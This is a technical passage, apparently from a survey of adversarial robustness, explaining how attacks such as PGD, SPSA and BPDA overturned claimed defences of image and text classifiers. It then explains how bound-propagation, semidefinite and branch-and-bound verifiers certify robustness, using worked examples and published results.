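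- Stochastic gradients occur when the defence randomly changes the input or the network. A gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at every step. This is expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in very long computations, for example when a defence runs an optimisation loop on the input before classifying it. The attacker can search only among points that the loop leaves unchanged, which avoids differentiating through it.

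### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Uesato and colleagues chose four defences that they suspected of obscurity, and adversarial training, which they did not suspect. They first reproduced the kind of attack that each defence's designers had used, then ran a stronger one on 1,000 random test images. For PixelDefend, they used only 100 images because it was so slow.

Their gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates slopes from pairs of evaluations in random directions. It averaged 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps. They used it where gradients were unavailable or impractical to compute, and adapted PGD to the other two suspect defences.

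| Defence | Data and ε | Accuracy, original kind of attack | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | PGD averaged over the randomness |
| Denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |
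| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Differentiating through that process gives vanishing gradients, so its designers' most effective attack used adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. SPSA, applied to the complete system, reduced accuracy much further. That result came from only 100 images, but Athalye and colleagues independently reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set using BPDA, a very different attack. The agreement between the two attacks makes the small sample less of a concern.

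The denoiser is a neural network that cleans the image before classification. It had won a 2017 competition against attackers with no access to the model. Its designers had again computed their adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, although the denoiser is fully differentiable. Ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy from 75% to zero.

SPSA was weaker than PGD against adversarial training, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed for only 0.2% of the images. This is evidence against gradient masking, though Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive.

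Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed but did not prove robustness to an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

Accuracy with random resizing and padding, which Uesato and colleagues also tested, fell from 32.8% to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten tries. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy, and a variant of it, which kept 15% with a smaller ε.

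One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. They also reported that adversarial examples computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, so their main attack had missed errors on at least 13% of the images. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

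By 2020, nearly every new defence was published with an adaptive attack, one designed against that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they examined from three leading conferences, using only known techniques.

Accuracy under attack did not fall to zero for all 13 defences. With mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, it fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The underlying network reaches 42.5% without the defence, so mixup inference added almost nothing, but the network remained fairly robust.

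Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for defences in general. But they did not drop any after seeing the results. Athalye and colleagues covered all the eligible papers at one conference, so their seven out of nine is a better estimate of how common the problem was at the time.

There is little recent evidence on how often attacks underestimate the error. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences, but the counts it cites come from papers published between 2017 and 2020. The corrections on RobustBench are newer, and those near the top of the list were under three percentage points. But a leaderboard that invites attacks probably makes the field look better than it is, because most defences are never tested again. In *On Evaluating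 Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues counted about one paper that re-evaluates earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones.

### The checks in order

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist, which includes the warning signs Athalye and colleagues had listed. Its main tests apply to almost any classifier, and those that take the least work come first here.

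**Does the error reach 100% as ε grows?** If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier assigns that grey image to a single class, so with ten equally common classes the adversarial error is at least 90%. At ε = 1 the adversary can turn any image into any other, so the error is 100% unless the classifier always gives the same answer. If the error found by an attack levels off below these values, the attack has underestimated it, and probably does so at smaller ε for the same reason.

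One of the 13 defences, an ensemble of networks based on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. Its designers took the fall in accuracy with rising ε as evidence against gradient masking. But with ten classes, accuracy at ε = 0.5 can be at most 10%, so their attack must have missed errors on almost 30% of the images. It missed them because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain and attacked the margin instead, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five random starts reduced it to below 5%.

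The error should also never fall as ε rises, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. If it falls, the attack at the larger ε has missed points it could have reached.

If more steps or restarts raise the measured error, the earlier figure was too low. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the error stops rising, and using at least ten random starts. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacking one defence took a million.

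Another of the 13 defences trains an ensemble of networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01 under PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most ε, half the width of the perturbation set, so a run that starts on the wrong side cannot reach the opposite edge. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages.

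| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps left accuracy at 10%, so it passed the doubling test. It still missed errors on a tenth of the images. When more steps don't change the result, the search has converged, but a different search may still find more errors.

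An iterative attack such as PGD should find more errors than a single-step attack such as FGSM, since it can take the same first step and then improve on it. If FGSM finds more, PGD is getting stuck or its step size is wrong. Plotting the loss against the number of steps for a few inputs often shows which. FGSM should never be the only test, because training against a one-step attack can produce a model on which FGSM finds almost no errors and PGD finds many.

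A white-box attack should find at least as many errors as a gradient-free or transferred attack, because it can use the model's gradients as well as everything a weaker attacker knows. If it finds fewer, it is using the gradients badly. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can do better on average and still fail on a group of images where only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points around each of about a hundred images. These points should not reveal errors that the gradient attack missed.

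The k-winners-take-all network fails this check. Its loss consists of tiny plateaus with jumps between them, so the gradient at a point describes only that point's plateau. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random points around the current one. Attacking with this estimate for 100 steps reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50% to 0.16%.

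A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The substitute network should resemble the target as closely as possible.

Randomised defences need another test, because randomness disrupts gradient-free attacks too. The attacker should fix the random draw and check whether the attack succeeds against the resulting deterministic network. If it fails, the attack probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Running the randomised network several times on unaltered images is also useful. One of the 13 defences misclassified clean inputs 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly.

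Printing the gradients and the scores takes a minute and shows whether the gradients are zero or the scores are extreme. In one of the 13 defences, the highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant, which should make no difference to a sound attack, lowered the measured accuracy from 24% to 18%. An attack with a loss suited to the defence lowered it to below 0.5%.

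### A text classifier that only looked robust

Extreme scores can also defeat attacks that never compute a gradient. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may replace words or alter characters, and many attacks choose each edit based on how the predicted probabilities change.

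The researchers took a classifier with 89% clean accuracy and divided its scores by a very small number, called the temperature. This raised its average confidence to almost 100% without changing any predictions, so every adversarial example for the original classifier still worked. But the probabilities now barely changed when an attack edited the text, which left little to guide the attack's search. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Under DeepWordBug, which changes characters, it rose from 20.1% to 65.6%.

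The remedy is to choose a new temperature that makes the classifier's confidences match the labels on a validation set, attack a copy rescaled with that temperature, and test the resulting texts on the original classifier. This returned accuracy under TextFooler to exactly 17.8%.

The same illusion can arise by accident. DDi-AT, a training method proposed as an improvement on adversarial training, gave 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler. Recalibration reduced this to 18.4%, eliminating nearly all of the apparent gain over ordinary training. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradient during training. Adding that step to other training methods had the same effect.

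Extreme underconfidence also hinders attacks, though less. Scaling the scores down so that every confidence was close to 50% raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%. Recalibration lowered it only to 31.5%, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 22.0%. An evaluation should therefore try several temperatures, including some below 1.

Comparing gradient-based with gradient-free attacks may also miss this problem if both depend on the predicted probabilities, because miscalibration can weaken both. An attack that uses only the predicted label would be unaffected, since rescaling never changes the label.

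### Why passing every check proves nothing

A failed check proves that an attack has missed errors, but passing doesn't prove that it found them all, because most of the checks compare one lower bound with another. If every attack misses the same misclassified points, these comparisons won't reveal the error. In terms of the inequality above, passing them shows only that obscurity is at least zero, which is true of every model.

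The example network shows how easily an attack can underestimate the error. With ε = 1, PGD from x = 0 misses the error at x = −1, even with extra steps, and so does FGSM. The gradient (−0.5) and the scores look normal. The attack also passes the test of increasing ε, because the margin on the right becomes negative too once x exceeds 2. It therefore estimates the smallest harmful distortion as 2, when the true value is about 0.857. Random starts reveal the mistake here only because a quarter of them lead to the error, and they would usually miss a much rarer error.

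Carlini and colleagues say their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that some defences that satisfy all of it are probably completely ineffective. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test for obscured gradients. They argue that some defences that use random noise obscure their gradients without showing those signs.

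In the successful re-evaluations, the attackers went beyond standard tests by reading each defence's code, working out which component was blocking the search and designing a loss or gradient estimate to get past it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this work cannot be automated. Results on k-winners-take-all networks support this: AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, left one network with 18.50% accuracy, while the attack designed for the defence left a similar network with 0.16%.

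## Certifying an upper bound by propagating bounds through the network

To certify an input, a verifier must find a positive lower bound on the gap s_y − s_j for each wrong class j, and each bound must hold over the whole perturbation set. With ten classes, this takes nine bounds.

The verifiers in this section follow the whole perturbation set through the network at once, because evaluating individual points, however many, can miss the lowest margin. The set of activations that the adversary can cause usually has a complicated, non-convex shape, so the verifiers replace it at each layer with a simpler set that contains it. The lowest margin over this larger set is at or below the true minimum. A positive result therefore proves that no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification, barring rounding errors, but a negative one may come from activations that no allowed input produces.

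### An interval for each neuron

IBP uses the crudest enclosure, a separate interval for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the intervals entering a layer by their centres μ and radii r. At the input, with the max norm, μ is the image and every radius is ε. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, turns them into

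μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new intervals run from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU never falls as its argument rises, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from relu(l) to relu(u). The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

Bounding the last layer's scores separately can give a loose bound on their difference. Suppose s_y = h + 1 and s_j = h, where h lies between 0 and 5. The separate bounds are s_y ≥ 1 and s_j ≤ 5, which guarantee only that s_y − s_j ≥ −4, although the difference is always 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by subtracting one row of weights from the other first and bounding the difference directly.

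On the example network with ε = 0.7, IBP gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| x + 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| h1 = relu(x + 1) | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| −x − 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| h2 = relu(−x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 |

The margin is 1.5 − 0.5 h1 − 4 h2, so IBP takes the highest value of each neuron and obtains 1.5 − 0.85 − 0.8 = −0.15. It fails to certify the input, although the true minimum is 0.55. Every interval in the table is exact, but the bound is loose because IBP combines the two maxima even though they occur at different inputs. h1 reaches 1.7 only at x = 0.7, and h2 reaches 0.2 only at x = −0.7. For ε between 0.5 and 1, the IBP bound is 3 − 4.5ε, so it certifies this input only for ε below 2/3, while the network is robust up to 6/7.

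### A triangle for each unstable neuron

A tighter verifier tracks how each neuron depends on the neurons before it. Linear equations describe affine layers exactly. They also describe a ReLU exactly if its input z stays on one side of zero, since the output is then always z or always 0. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, need an approximation.

The graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle with three sides:

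h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. It overestimates the ReLU most at the bend.

In the example, h1 is stable and equals x + 1. The input of h2 is z = −x − 0.5, with l = −1.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper side becomes h2 ≤ 0.1 − x/7. Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ 1.5 − 0.5(x + 1) − 4(0.1 − x/7) = 0.6 + x/14.

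The bound is lowest at x = −0.7, where it equals 0.55, which proves the input robust. This is the exact minimum because the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval and the true minimum is at one of those ends. The same holds for every ε up to 1, so the triangle certifies the input for every ε below 6/7. At ε = 1, it gives the true minimum of −0.5.

### How several unstable neurons lose exactness

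A two-neuron example from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, shows what goes wrong. The network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

p = relu(x1 + x2)

q = relu(x1 − x2)

Suppose the margin is 2.5 − p − q. If both neurons are active, p + q equals 2x1. If only one is active, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2. None of these can exceed 2, so the lowest margin is 0.5 and the input is robust.

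Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2. Their upper lines are p ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and q ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Together, these allow p + q to reach x1 + 2, which is 3 at x1 = 1. The lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.5, so the proof fails. At the input (1, 0), for instance, the triangles allow each neuron to output 1.5, but each actually outputs 1.

The line for p is exact only at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square, and the line for q only at the other two corners, so no input makes both exact. A network with hundreds of unstable neurons has the same problem on a larger scale. Depth makes it worse because overestimates in one layer widen the ranges from l to u in the next, which makes the triangles larger.

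### Backward linear bounds

Finding the lowest margin that all the triangles allow requires solving a linear programme, which means minimising a linear objective under linear constraints. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), avoids the linear programme by keeping only one line above each ReLU and one below. DeepPoly, a verifier from another group, uses the same kind of bounds.

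CROWN works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative, since a higher output then lowers the margin. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the input remains. The margin is then at least w·x + c for some weights w and constant c. With the max norm, the minimum of this expression over the perturbation set is its value at the original input minus ε‖w‖₁, just as for a linear classifier. In the example, the minimum of 0.6 + x/14 is 0.6 − 0.7/14 = 0.55.

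The upper line is fixed, but any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line. CROWN chooses a slope for each neuron according to the range of its input, which raised the certified distortion by up to 26% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. CROWN computed a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

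A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search over a family of valid bounds. Since every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, the search can stop at any time, much as an attack can stop at any time and still give a valid lower bound on the error.

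All these methods need the range from l to u for every hidden neuron before they can draw its lines. CROWN obtains the ranges by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output and running the backward pass from there. Using IBP instead takes less computation, but its wider ranges make every later bound looser.

### The linear programme and its dual

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) starts from the full triangles. For each wrong class j, it poses a linear programme that minimises s_y − s_j over all inputs and activations that satisfy the constraints. The programme has a variable for every activation in the network, so running a standard solver for every image and class is too slow.

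Their solution uses the dual, a companion maximisation problem that every linear minimisation has. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a value at or below the original minimum, which is what a certificate needs. A solver that stops early on the original minimisation may report a value above the minimum, which is not a valid lower bound.

Wong and Kolter show that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients. For each unstable neuron, the dual has one free number between 0 and 1, which is the slope of the lower line. They set this number to u/(u − l) instead of optimising it, so one backward pass gives a bound. Salman and colleagues later showed that this choice gives exactly the same bound as Fast-Lin.

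Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST to make this bound small and obtained a certified error of 5.8% at ε = 0.1. A certificate that other researchers developed at the same time gave 35% and applied only to networks with one hidden layer.

### Semidefinite relaxation

That 35% came from the first semidefinite certificate, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) presented in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Their network had a clean error of 4.2%. The certificate bounds how steep the margin can be anywhere in the perturbation set and multiplies that bound by ε. The steepness bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation for each pair of classes serves every test image. But it allows any combination of active and inactive neurons, including combinations that no input in the set produces.

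The same researchers' second method, in *Semidefinite relaxations*, handles any number of layers. It rewrites h = relu(z) as three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h(h − z) = 0.

The last condition forces h to be either 0 or z, and the other two select the larger. The only difficulty is that the last condition contains products of variables. The method replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. If the entries are actual products, the matrix has rank one, but a rank-one constraint is not convex. The relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which gives a convex problem called a semidefinite programme.

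The matrix contains products of different neurons, so it restricts them jointly. In the two-neuron example it limits p + q to 1 + √2, about 2.41, so the margin is at least 0.09 and the proof succeeds. For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter. The advantage of the semidefinite relaxation grows with the size of the layer. For m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear programme's bound on the sum of the outputs grows in proportion to md, while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than m√d + d√m.

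They tested 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1 on three networks, none of which had been trained on the new bound.

| Network and training | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error, semidefinite | Certified error, linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, first semidefinite bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| One hidden layer, Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Three hidden layers, PGD examples | 9% | 18% | 100% |

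The first network's certified error had been 35%, so a tighter proof lowered it by 15 percentage points without changing the weights. On the second network, even the linear programme's bound is close to the attack error. About 20% of that network's neurons are unstable on a typical input, compared with 75% in the first, and the linear relaxation is exact for stable neurons.

The 100% in the last row probably makes linear programmes look worse than they are, because this one used hidden ranges from IBP. The semidefinite programme used the same ranges, though, and its certified error exceeded 90% without them. Looseness may not fully explain the gap between 9% and 18%. After the PGD attack, the images without a certificate had an average margin of 1.2, against 4.5 for the certified ones, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images.

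For networks with 350 to 500 hidden neurons, the semidefinite programme took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear programme took about 5.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

Multi-neuron relaxations also restrict neurons jointly, but with linear constraints. Ideally they would use the convex hull of a whole layer, the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of its inputs and outputs. The computation needed to find this hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) works with overlapping groups of three to five neurons.

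For each group, it encloses the possible ReLU inputs in a polytope, a region with flat sides. It cuts this region wherever one of the inputs changes sign, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece. It then computes an approximate convex hull of the pieces together with their outputs, and adds the resulting constraints to a linear programme. In the two-neuron example, p + q is at most 2 on each of the four pieces, so it is at most 2 on their hull. The bound on the margin is 0.5, which is exact.

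On networks with ReLUs, PRIMA certified up to 14% more images than earlier methods.

The table compares the methods on the two-neuron example, where the true lowest margin is 0.5. The compute figures come from different machines and networks, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What it keeps | Cost | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | an interval for each neuron | two forward passes | −1.5 |
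| CROWN, DeepPoly | two lines for each ReLU | about a minute for 10,000 neurons | −0.5 |
| Linear programme | a triangle for each ReLU | about 5 minutes for up to 500 neurons | −0.5 |
| Semidefinite programme | products of pairs of neurons | about 25 minutes for up to 500 neurons | 0.09 |
| Joint hull of both neurons | all combinations in the group | exponential in the size of the group | 0.5 |

### The relaxation barrier

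By 2019, researchers had proposed many fast verifiers that relax each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues proved that none of them can give a tighter bound than the linear programme that uses a triangle for every unstable ReLU and the tightest ranges that such triangles allow. Solving the dual does not help, because its optimal value is the same. The remaining practical question was how far the fast methods were from this limit, since better algorithms could improve them only by that much while still relaxing each ReLU separately.

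Salman and colleagues answered this question by computing the limit directly. They solved two linear programmes for each hidden neuron to find lower and upper bounds on its value, then one for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they also ran PGD, Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

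| Training | ε | Attack error (PGD) | Certified, exact solver | Certified, best single-neuron relaxation | Certified, fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

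In the second row, this computation narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds from 55 percentage points to 46. Across the seven tests on networks with ordinary or PGD training, the best relaxation closes between 3% and 36% of the gap between the fast bound and the lower bound from the PGD attack.

The wide bracket in the second row comes mainly from the relaxation, not from errors that PGD missed. The exact solver proves that the true error is at most 34.37%, so the relaxation accounts for at least 27 of the remaining 46 points. Its share may be larger, because the solver hit its time limit on some images.

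In the last row, by contrast, the solver finished on every image and found a true error of 14.45%, which the best relaxation overestimates by less than three points. Gowal and colleagues found a similarly small gap on MNIST for networks trained on the IBP bound. At ε = 0.3, IBP gave a certified error of 8.21%, and an exact solver, which takes much more computation, lowered it only to 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. The barrier therefore matters most when verifying a network that was trained without regard to the verifier.

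### What lies beyond the barrier

Salman and colleagues' limit does not apply to relaxations that treat neurons jointly, such as the semidefinite and multi-neuron methods. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every continuous piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a single-hidden-layer network that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound exactly.

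With more inputs the answer is no. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that a relaxation can fail even if it computes the exact convex hull of every layer. Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes

u1 = relu(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)

u2 = relu(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is zero. In either case the output is at least 1. But the first layer can produce both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any convex set that contains its outputs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output of the network would be 0. The true minimum is 1, and the relaxation cannot prove anything above 0.

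Constraints on later layers do not help, because they cannot remove the point (1, 1) from the set that the first layer passes on. Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together also fails on some networks. They call this a universal convex barrier.

They also prove that there are two ways to avoid this limitation. One is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one with extra ReLUs, after which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. No single-neuron relaxation can be made exact this way, even for the maximum of two numbers. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each separately. Exact verifiers do something similar when they split unstable neurons into active and inactive cases.

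These theorems concern what is possible with unlimited computation. In practice, the computation needed for multi-neuron constraints is often the tighter limit, as Shmuel and Katz (2026) found in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. They compute these constraints only for a few neurons where the single-neuron bounds seem loosest, and pass the results to Marabou, a verifier that splits neurons. With a limit of just under four hours per query, Marabou settled 301 of 344 robustness queries this way, compared with 202 using DeepPoly's bounds alone and 94 using constraints on nearly all neurons. But on one of the six networks, it settled all 36 queries with the full set of constraints and only 29 with the partial set. All six were small, fully connected networks that classified MNIST digits.

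The largest recent gains are for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance (ℓ2), where bounding each coordinate with a separate interval is especially loose. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. α-CROWN treats the input ball exactly, but it constructs its linear bounds on the activation functions over a box of hidden values.

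*SDP-CROWN* (2025) keeps the speed of backward bounds but uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that only need to hold inside an ellipsoid. It handles networks with 65,000 neurons, far more than earlier semidefinite verifiers could. Its ellipsoids must line up with the coordinate axes, but a layer's weights usually tilt them. An aligned ellipsoid that encloses a narrow, tilted one can be much larger. Chiu and colleagues remove much of this loss by also keeping the tilted ellipsoid.

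Their results for four networks without special training for verification are below, converted from accuracies to errors. The last column adds neuron splitting.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Attack error (PGD) | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Chiu and colleagues | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 1.5% | 100% | 67% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 2% | 97% | 58% | 31% | 13.5% |
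| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 24.5% | 95% | 65.5% | 48.5% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 32/255 | 36.5% | 99.5% | 91% | 60.5% | 51% |

For the first network, a better enclosure reduces the certified error from 100% to 9.5% in about four seconds per image. This confirms that the network was robust on most of the images that α-CROWN could not certify. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 14.5% of the images remain undecided even with splitting, which took 49 seconds per image on average. Chiu and colleagues derive versions of their bound for other norms but report experiments only for ℓ2, so it is not yet clear how much the method would narrow the brackets that Salman and colleagues measured in the max norm.

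## Exact verification and what attacks miss when the truth is known

Relaxations are inexact because they let an unstable ReLU output values that no input produces. A complete verifier avoids this by treating the neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. Given enough time, it either proves an input robust or finds a misclassified point, so it gives the exact adversarial error instead of a bound. Researchers can then count the errors that an attack missed.

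### A ReLU as a choice between two lines

Tjeng and colleagues write the search for a misclassified point as a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU, h = relu(z), whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u. They add a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u s, and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

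If s = 0, the third condition makes h = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If s = 1, the fourth condition becomes h ≤ z, so h = z and the neuron is active. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions would allow h to reach u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle in the previous section. The triangle relaxation is therefore this programme without the requirement that s be a whole number.

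Stable neurons need no s, so it helps to tighten the ranges before the search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute each range with intervals, then solve a linear programme only for neurons that might still be unstable. On one small MNIST network, this cut the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. Using the exact values of l and u has a far larger effect. Three earlier verifiers had replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. Doing the same here raised the average time to 77 minutes.

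### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers and most current complete verifiers search by branch and bound, which works as follows.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, no misclassified point exists, and the verifier discards the problem.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two, one part with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
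3. Treat each part in the same way. If the verifier discards every part, the input is robust.
4. If a part has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there, and a linear programme finds the exact lowest margin. If it is negative, the verifier has found a misclassified point.

On the example network with ε = 0.7, IBP gave a bound of −0.15 and could not certify the input. The only unstable neuron is h2, which is active when x is below −0.5.

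| Case | x | h1 | h2 | IBP bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.7 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.15 |
| h2 inactive | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 0 | 0.65 |
| h2 active | −0.7 to −0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.45 |

Both parts have positive bounds, which is enough to prove the input is robust. The smaller bound, 0.45, is still below the true minimum of 0.55 because the highest values of h1 and h2 still occur at different inputs.

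With ε = 1, the inactive part has a bound of 0.5, so the verifier discards it. The active part has a bound of −0.75 but no remaining unstable neurons, so its margin is exactly 3 + 3.5x, with a minimum of −0.5 at x = −1. Branch and bound therefore finds the error that PGD missed when it started from x = 0.

The two-neuron example of the previous section needs more than one split. Its margin is 2.5 − p − q, with a true minimum of 0.5, and the triangles gave a lower bound of −0.5. If p is inactive, the margin is 2.5 − q, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier discards that part. If p is active, the bound stays at −0.5 and the verifier must also split q. The margin is then 2.5 − 2x1 with q active and 2.5 − x1 − x2 with q inactive, and neither can fall below 0.5. The proof takes five bounds, counting the one for the original problem.

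N unstable neurons lead to 2^N parts in the worst case, but searches usually stop much earlier. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of a leading verifier on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 parts. The bound stayed the same or rose in at least 96.6% of the steps from a part to one of its halves. They used this pattern to split several neurons at once without computing the bounds in between, which reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

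*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the method works for any type of network, not just those with ReLUs, as long as there is a suitable bounding method for it.

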